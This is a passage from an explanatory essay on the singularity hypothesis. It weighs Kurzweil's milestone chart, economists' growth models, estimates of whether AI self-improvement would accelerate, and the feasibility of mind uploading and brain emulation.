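The picture people remember from the book is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots events including the first life, the first mammals, Homo sapiens, farming, writing, printing and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line across billions of years.

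A line like that means the wait after each milestone is always about the same fraction of the time between that milestone and the present. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by one 500 years ago, then one 250 years ago, and so on, with the gaps shrinking towards zero at the present day. This is the hyperbola again, reaching infinity at the present, where the time axis ends.

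The blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with most of Kurzweil's forecast, noticed in 2005 that the chart stopped about thirty years earlier. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions on the scale of farming or the computer should by then be arriving about once a week. Kelly took up the point in The Technium, arguing that such a chart shows a singularity "now" whenever it is drawn. By this argument, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

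Kurzweil replied to both men that a line on this kind of chart can't be extended into the future, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present has no room for it. He said that a forecast needs ordinary calendar years on the horizontal axis, and that the chart was only meant to show that change had sped up in the past. This answers Drum, but it also means that the chart cannot supply a date, despite its title. Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests entirely on his forecast of computing power.

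Kelly's argument depends on people at each date drawing up their own list of events. If a fixed list really does converge on 2000, but is cut off at 1900 with ages measured from there, the points no longer lie on a straight line, because the last few gaps are too long. The data could therefore be used, in principle, to tell one "now" from another. Franklin would have got a straight line only if his own list had included many events from the 1700s that people today leave out. It quite likely would have, since people in every age know more about recent events and find them more important.

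The choice of milestones therefore has a lot of influence on the result. When critics accused Kurzweil of choosing events to fit his line, he plotted fifteen lists by other people, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The points scattered more but showed the same trend. This makes it implausible that he rigged the chart, but it doesn't remove the problem of hindsight, because all fifteen lists came from people who lived at about the same time and shared the same view of the past. Historians in the year 3000 might well count everything from the steam engine to the smartphone as a single event.

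Kurzweil's fifteen lists drew on data collected by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who came to the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis took milestones from thirteen sources and assumed they were all equally important, so that a shorter gap meant faster change. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve, partly for its fit and partly because he thought nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. The S-curve implied that change was already at its fastest and that milestones would now come further and further apart. Modis also rejected Kurzweil's "knee of the curve".

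Kurzweil could answer that his theory already includes a chain of S-curves. Modis thought that the whole chain forms one large S-curve, but we can't tell from the milestones whether he was right until the curve starts to bend. His version also implies that if the universe is at the middle of its S-curve of complexity, it is about halfway through its life. A few dozen dates are weak evidence for such a large claim.

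Douglas Hofstadter objected more to the mixture of claims than to the curve. In 2007 he told *American Scientist* that the books of Kurzweil and Moravec mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them. At the time, he expected machines to match human thought only in the distant future. By 2023, programs that could write and converse had changed his mind, and he said in an interview that he now feared AI would soon eclipse people. His reversal counts in favour of Kurzweil's timetable for AI, but it isn't evidence for the chart.

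### What economists found

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for von Foerster's hunch in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Once one person has an idea, everyone can use it, so a population twice as large should come up with twice as many useful ideas. Kremer assumed that for most of history, better technology fed more people but left each of them about as poor as before. The larger population then had more ideas, which allowed it to grow further. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the population, so the population follows a hyperbola.

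Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, and found that population growth was about half a percentage point a year higher for each extra billion people. Ancient population figures are mostly informed guesses, so he added a test that depends on them less. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had better technology when Europeans reached the others after 1500. The regions' technology did rank in exactly that order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but this is still better evidence for the feedback between people and ideas than any fitted curve.

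Kremer's model also allows the acceleration to end. Once people become rich enough, they have fewer children, so extra output stops leading to extra inventors. Population stopped following von Foerster's curve for this reason.

Economic output follows a similar path, towards an even earlier date. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows that world output between the years 1 and 1973 fits a curve that reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. Nobody made that forecast at the time, because the historian Angus Maddison did not publish the figures until 2001.

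In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth instead of a hyperbola. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years or less in the industrial era. Each period grew on the order of a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that another might begin within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days. His caution is appropriate because he had only two transitions to learn from. Output never becomes infinite in his model because growth in every period is exponential. The model also doesn't predict a particular year for the next jump.

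David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to extend the hyperbola. He used world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and added random shocks to the growth equation, which gave a range of futures instead of one line. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth could deplete, some of the explosions turned into collapses. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than his model predicts. His date is 42 years later than the date from the 1–1973 data, and most of the extra information comes from decades in which growth slowed.

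In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity instead of extending a trend. He considered whether cheap computing can replace other inputs or only work alongside them. If computers can do what workers do, firms will use more of them as they get cheaper, and growth will accelerate. If every job still needs a person, cheap computing becomes a small part of costs and the slowest part of the economy limits growth. In the accelerating case, productivity and wages should grow at an increasing rate, and owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Nordhaus checked seven such signs, mainly in American data. Five were absent, and the other two were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be around a century away. His data predate today's AI models, but the tests can be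 repeated every few years.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon measured how much American output grew beyond what extra work, education and machinery could explain. Economists use this unexplained growth as a rough gauge of technical progress.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

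Gordon's explanation is that electricity, engines, running water and modern medicine transformed life between 1870 and 1970, and that a country can only make such changes once. Computers brought one decade of faster growth. Critics reply that the growth figures leave out free digital services. Gordon answers that earlier figures also left out much of the value of clean water and lower child mortality, so they understated those gains too. His argument is the stronger one, but he is also extrapolating when he expects decades of slow growth, and a new technology could overturn his forecast as contraception overturned von Foerster's.

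Kremer's mechanism explains both the long acceleration and its end. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent in the 2010s, whereas hyperbolic growth would have required the rate to rise. Growth could accelerate again if something other than births, such as machines, began to multiply the number of minds working on new ideas. Two thousand years of population estimates cannot show when that might happen, because it depends on how the machines develop.

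## Would machines that improve themselves keep speeding up?

Machines could multiply the number of minds working on new ideas, as births used to do. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, argued in 1965 that they would also be better minds than ours, and that this would set off an "intelligence explosion". His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
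2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step of Good's argument doesn't follow, though he thought it followed "unquestionably". As Ord notes, Good took it for granted that the process would repeat. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, that machine designs one 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would improve for ever, but none would be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The simplest premise that makes the last step follow is that each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain at least as large. If every machine designed one 10 per cent better than itself, the 73rd successor would be a thousand times better than the first.

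Good's question is now a research topic inside the companies that might answer it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, took it for the title of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that a critic could see which step to attack:

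1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the cleverest human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each of his premises holds only if there are no defeaters, his term for obstacles such as a disaster, a ban or a loss of interest. Fisher and Severini think he should have given more weight to rivalry between developers, as Vinge did.

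He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI by a method they can extend. Having a child produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to get a child twice as clever. Training neural networks has turned out to be an extendible method. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly produced babble, while GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages.

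The third premise needs the assumption that Good left out. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought it unlikely that a 10 per cent gain in one generation would yield only 5 per cent in the next. He argued that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design, since Turing helped to invent the computer while an average person, whose ability is only slightly lower, designs nothing of importance.

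Turing's example is weak evidence. He worked on a new subject, when some of the best ideas had not yet been found. The example shows that cleverer people get further from the same starting point, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether the next improvement is harder to find than the last.

Proportionate gains alone would not make progress speed up, either. If every round took the same time, growth would only be exponential, at a constant percentage rate. A model of whether progress would accelerate has to include time and the difficulty of the research. Economists already had such a model.

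### The idea equation

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 for how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets their general productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. The higher β is, the more the percentage growth rate falls each time technology doubles.

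With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to keep rising. If λ and β are equal, that number has to double every time technology doubles.

AI changes this because the technology can supply the researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The number of AI researchers is then C × A. Putting that in place of L gives

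dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup> again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the research force, which speeds up research by an amount that depends on λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find by an amount that depends on β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which puts r above 1, and slows down if β is larger, which puts r below 1.

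The table shows a case on each side. The first doubling takes a year in both. In the fast case λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, and in the slow case λ is 0.4 and β is 0.8.

| Doubling of A | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 5th | 4 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| 10th | 1 month | 12 months | 12 years |
| All ten together | 3.9 years | 10 years | 47 years |

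After ten doublings, A is about a thousand times its starting level in every column. With r = 1.4, the formula would reach infinity a few months later, unless rounds of improvement stopped getting shorter. In the slow case, progress never stops, but if AI researchers took a year to double their own efficiency the first time, the tenth doubling alone would take them twelve years.

Ord warns that this model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. He treats it as roughly a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more productive.

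### Estimating the exponent

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio from records of past research. If software efficiency and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates, the extra researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if efficiency doubled fourteen times while the number of researchers doubled ten times, the ratio would be 1.4. If the ratio is above 1, progress would speed up once AI did the research.

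Papers in this field often call the ratio r as well. It differs from Ord's exponent, though both are above 1 in the same cases. "Return on research" is a clearer name for the ratio.

Eth and Davidson collected measurements of how quickly software came to need less computing power for the same result. For language models, the computing needed for training halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen. The halving time was sixteen months for image recognition, by one measure, and four months for programs that play Go. For AI software in general, Eth and Davidson estimated about six months. They compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put the return above 1.

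The data behind such comparisons are sparse. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements of software progress as rare, and the chess engine Stockfish as one of the few good cases. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used the best data they could find, which were on image recognition, and adjusted the result step by step.

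| Step | Return on research |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that come with ever larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their median estimate of the return is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies roughly a 60 per cent chance that the return is above 1.

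The adjustments affect the final figure more than the data do. The second row doubles the return, a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 gives a final figure of about 1.0, right at the threshold, while using 2.5 gives 1.5. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers.

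Even a return of 1.2 would speed up progress only gently. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values for duplicated work and the contribution of computing power, it gives an exponent of about 1.05, so each doubling of software takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. The return would also fall as software approached the best that any program could do. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this limit is 6 to 16 years of progress away, at recent rates. If it is about 40 doublings away, near the middle of their range, the return would drop below 1 after about seven doublings, when software had improved roughly a hundredfold.

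They still forecast a dramatic speedup, because progress would jump as soon as AI took over the research. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this 900-fold increase in thought to make software progress about 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. They give a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even while it was slowing down.

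#### Other loops

Software research is only one of the feedback loops. A better AI might also design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of fields that help one another. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in its own field by 0.7 per cent and in the other by 0.4 per cent. Neither field would accelerate on its own, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and both accelerate.

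In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity in the mathematical sense within six years. The feedback loop in software research might therefore need little help from the rest of the economy. But the six-year figure comes from a growth formula, and the simulation assumes that AI can do all software research.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automated research would speed this up but might not cause it alone. Jafari and colleagues add that reinvested profits can drive runaway growth only if doubling a company's capital more than doubles the new capital it generates.

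#### Where the loop stands now

The estimates so far concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They multiplied three quantities: the return on research, how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes as software improves. A product above 1 means progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

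They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On their figures, the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in the score makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that since coding agents appeared, a one-point rise has made it about 9 per cent more productive. That puts the loop at about 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, though they find ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

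A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 0.6, each improvement leads to about 1.5 more before the chain dies out, so progress is about 2.5 times as fast as outside inputs alone would make it. The extra speed would depend on companies continuing to add people and chips. The 9 per cent figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it is only as reliable as those reports.

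### Harder ideas

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that science runs into a "complexity brake", because researchers need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system such as the brain. They thought that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding would therefore come slowly. They also described AI programs as brittle, able to do one narrow job but producing nonsense outside it.

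Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves feared, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed. That reply was weak, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The progress of AI since then is a better reply to them, and to David Linden's similar objection. A single model can now write, translate and program, and engineers never had to work out how people think to build it. But the models are still much better at some tasks than at others, and nobody fully understands how they work. The complexity brake may therefore be real for understanding AI, even though it did not stop people from building it.

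Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured something like this brake in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Across the American economy, it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2010s. By the 2010s, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

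These findings show that β is above 0, so a fixed team would make slower and slower progress, but they don't show that β is larger than λ. In the chip industry, the number of researchers grew 18-fold over four decades, which is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is a return of about 5, far above the threshold, even though chips are the example people cite most often as proof that ideas are getting harder to find. For the economy as a whole, the same group's figures imply a return of only about a third.

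So falling research productivity doesn't settle whether self-improving machines would keep speeding up, and the return on research has to be measured in the field where the AI will work. If AI research is more like chip design than like the whole economy, self-improvement could accelerate. Faster chips have not led to runaway progress on their own because, until recently, they could not do a chip designer's job.

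The philosopher David Thorstad brought several objections together in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He argues that this would require the extraordinary assumption that growth stays fast through many rounds of improvement, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom offers enough evidence for it. He objects that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical resources run out. He also points to chess, where ratings rose only steadily while computing power grew exponentially.

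The chess argument again depends on a logarithmic scale, and a loop doesn't need performance to rise exponentially on any test, as long as better machines do enough extra research. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Researchers have since quantified the assumption he called unsupported, but their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The estimates also give some support to his point about duration. On Davidson and Houlden's median figures, the acceleration ends after about a hundredfold improvement, and further gains come more and more slowly. That might be enough to produce machines much cleverer than people, but the acceleration would not continue to the limits of physics.

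### Not enough computers

AI researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its products, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If machines supplied a million extra researchers overnight, those researchers would have to share the existing chips.

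How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Suppose that research effort depends equally on thought and on the computing power used for experiments, and that the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. If thought and computing can replace each other moderately well, as Davidson and Houlden assume, research effort rises about 32-fold. If they can replace each other only half as easily, research effort almost doubles, and even a millionfold rise in researchers would add very little more. In the second case the loop would die out however clever the machines were.

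Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closer to the truth. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, to see how the companies shifted between people and computing as their relative prices changed. In their basic model, thought could easily replace computing. When they allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, extra thought or computing was nearly useless without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

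The best reply to the objection is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a training method becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given kind. Eth and Davidson think such gains could keep the loop going despite limited computing power and the months it takes to train each new model. But researchers may learn most from experiments almost as large as the latest models, and those have grown as fast as the supply of chips. In one survey that Davidson and Houlden report, AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the computing power they would work only 40 per cent more slowly. If they are right, the need for experiments slows progress but does not stop it.

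Bottlenecks can also appear inside the software. If training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI makes only the second a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of the work than with others, producing "growth spurts" that stall when the parts it helps less with make up most of the cost. They suggest that AI will help most where it is inexpensive to check whether a change worked, as with making a model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

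### Better at what?

In a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly objected that intelligence is not a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which a person can't, and calculators have long been better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. If he is right, Good's first premise, a machine that surpasses people at everything, would require many separate achievements, and there is no reason to expect them to arrive together.

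The AI researcher François Chollet argued the same year that intelligence is always specific to particular problems in a particular setting, so improving a brain alone soon stops helping. He pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries help scientists make more discoveries, and that its progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that measure, a program that had practised ten thousand tasks might be less intelligent than a child who learned an unfamiliar one in a few minutes.

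Chalmers had already offered a reply in 2010. His argument requires an ability for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to create systems with more of it, and it requires other abilities that people care about to rise along with it, at least loosely. The obvious candidate is the ability to do AI research, and we can ask whether a machine is getting better at that without ranking every kind of intelligence on one scale.

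The loop can then still work, but Kelly's objection now applies to the second half of the reply, the assumption that other abilities follow. So far they have followed further than he expected, since the same models that write code also translate, summarise and hold a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues still build the objection into their model by separating the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The narrow abilities can speed up their own improvement while the broad ones do not accelerate, because they are not part of the loop. An acceleration might cover coding, much of mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but not work that is hard to check.

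Ord reaches a similar conclusion about software efficiency. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can mark. With unlimited computing power, a model could practise such problems endlessly, but it isn't clear that this would help with problems where nobody can write a rule for marking the answers. Even if efficiency passed every limit on the chart, the system might still be worse than a person at tasks that can't be marked this way.

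## What would it take to upload a mind into a network?

If machines learn to improve themselves, people will struggle to keep up, because they can't replace their brains with faster ones. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec proposed that people could move their minds into computers. A mind that ran as a program could switch to faster hardware whenever engineers built it. Kurzweil hopes to get there more gradually, by linking living brains to computers. Both men saw this as the way for people to take part in the singularity.

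Uploading alone might not be enough to bring about a singularity. An uploaded mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would be what Vinge called weakly superhuman, meaning faster but no better. Making it cleverer would require knowing which connections to change, and the best-studied method of uploading copies a brain without explaining how it works.

### "Uploading minds into a networked database"

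The popular idea of uploading a mind into a network depends on four assumptions: a mind is a pattern of information, someone can read that pattern out of a brain, something other than a brain can run it, and many such patterns can share one network.

A mind is a process that has to run, so storing it in a database would not be enough to upload it. A complete list of a person's neurons and connections, saved on a disk, would have no thoughts, just as a musical score makes no sound until someone plays it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) ranks levels of success in uploading and puts a "brain database" near the bottom. Higher levels include a model that sleeps and wakes like a brain, a model that can do and learn whatever people can, and a model that keeps one particular person's memories and skills, which is the only one of these that would be an upload of a specific person.

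*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces what happens inside a system, and not just its outward behaviour. It illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Recording more of a person's life would be of limited help. Sandberg and Bostrom put a lifetime of recordings at under 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, while a brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> connection strengths, and the recordings would also have to reveal which neurons connect to which.

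The assumption about sharing a network is the easiest to grant, though the speed of light limits how far apart the computers running a single mind could be. A fairly simple brain model updates itself about a thousand times per second, and in a thousandth of a second light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre. If all the parts of a mind had to exchange signals at every step, the computers running it in real time would have to be within about 200 kilometres of one another. To run it a thousand times faster, they would have to be within about 200 metres. So each mind would probably occupy one building, and the network would carry messages between minds, much as it does between people now.

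### Replacing the brain piece by piece

In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. The surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient gets a button that switches between the real tissue and the program, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the patient notices no difference. The surgeon then connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Others describe the same procedure done one neuron at a time.

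This procedure is appealing because the patient stays conscious and can object at any point. But the button only tests for differences the patient can notice in a few minutes. A program that reacted correctly but could not form new memories, or had lost some old ones, might pass.

Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that anyone would upload a person this way first. The equipment would have to scan living, changing tissue and connect to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, without disturbing the rest of the brain. Anyone with such equipment could also take a brain apart and scan the pieces, which is easier.

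### Linking the brain to the cloud

Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that tiny robots will travel through the brain's smallest blood vessels and connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles most abstract thought, to simulated neurons in the cloud. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which made language and technology possible, except that the skull would no longer limit its size. Only the part in the cloud would keep growing, so nearly all of a person's thinking would eventually happen there.

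The closest existing technology is far from being able to upload a mind. Neuralink's implant, which lets paralysed people control a computer, has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 16 million of the cerebral cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that three people had the implant by 2025, that the fastest could send about 8 bits per second by moving a cursor, and that some electrode threads slipped out of place in one person.

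Sandberg and Bostrom discuss a proposal for a network of optical fibres to carry signals from tiny robots throughout the brain. The fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, equal to about 41 per cent of the brain's blood volume, and could obstruct blood flow if they ran through the vessels.

Even a perfect link would not upload anyone by itself. It would give a person extra thinking capacity, but their old memories would stay in the brain and die with it unless something copied them out. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore don't count this route as brain emulation, and consider its feasibility "ill-defined".

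### Scanning a brain and running the copy

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it cell by cell. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's participants thought the images would need to show details of about 5 nanometres. Software then builds a model from the images by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses, where one neuron signals to another, and estimating each cell's type and the strength of each connection. A computer runs the model by repeatedly calculating what every neuron does next. The model also needs a body and surroundings,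 real or simulated, but these would take a tiny share of the computing power.

Uploading a mind would not require understanding how a brain produces thought. If the copy has the right parts and the right rules for how they interact, it should think. This would avoid David Linden's objection that brain data can accumulate much faster than insight.

The plan depends on there being a level below which finer details can be ignored. Someone emulating an old computer can track its bits and ignore its electrons. Turbulent water has no such level, since the smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this respect.

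The level of detail required also determines how large a computer would be needed. The table below gives their estimates for simulating one human brain in real time, with each row adding detail to the one above.

| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires, and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
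| Concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Proteins and the states of the complexes they form | 100 million | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Every single molecule | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

Most of the workshop's participants expected one of the first three rows to be enough, though two thought proteins might matter, at least in early emulations. Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, is a hundredth of even the first row's. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer can do more than 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, so two or three Fugakus would cover the first row, but the second would take about 25,000. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the second row was enough, computers could run a human emulation before 2050, provided they kept improving at their historical rate.

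### What researchers have mapped

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers have finished connectomes only for small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | Synapses in that map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Whole nervous system | About 5,000 |
| Fruit fly (adult female) | 139,255 in the brain | Whole brain | About 50 million |
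| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 523 million |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | 150 million |

The fly figures come from Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article on whether a wiring map is enough to run a brain. The others come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons. The human sample, which surgeons removed while treating a patient's epilepsy, contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when the map came out. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest so far, with about 166,000 neurons.

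#### The worm

The worm's case shows that a wiring diagram can be of little use on its own. Researchers published the worm's first diagram in 1986, after 15 years of piecing it together from several animals. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011, and its virtual worm can crawl. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, also senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. But nobody has reproduced everything the worm does, including learning, even though it has only about 300 neurons.

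This is largely because researchers knew how the worm's neurons were connected but not how active they were. Even now, the largest recordings cover only about half of a worm's neurons at once.

#### The fly

Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues at Berkeley published a model of the whole fly brain in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly leaks the total away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The wiring and synapse counts come from a map of the fly's brain, and a separate program predicted which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Every neuron has the same threshold and electrical properties, because nobody could measure them cell by cell, and a single number sets the strength of every synapse.

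When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. The team also predicted which other neurons were involved and tested many of these predictions by using light to switch on cells in living flies. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. That is a striking result for a model that leaves out so much, and good evidence that wiring determines a lot in these circuits. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, and the team had used the feeding circuit to set the strength of the model's synapses. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, unlike those in a real brain.

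In March 2026 Michael Andregg, the head of the start-up Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His company had connected the Berkeley model to a virtual body, which walked, cleaned its head, turned towards smells and ate. But the company's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

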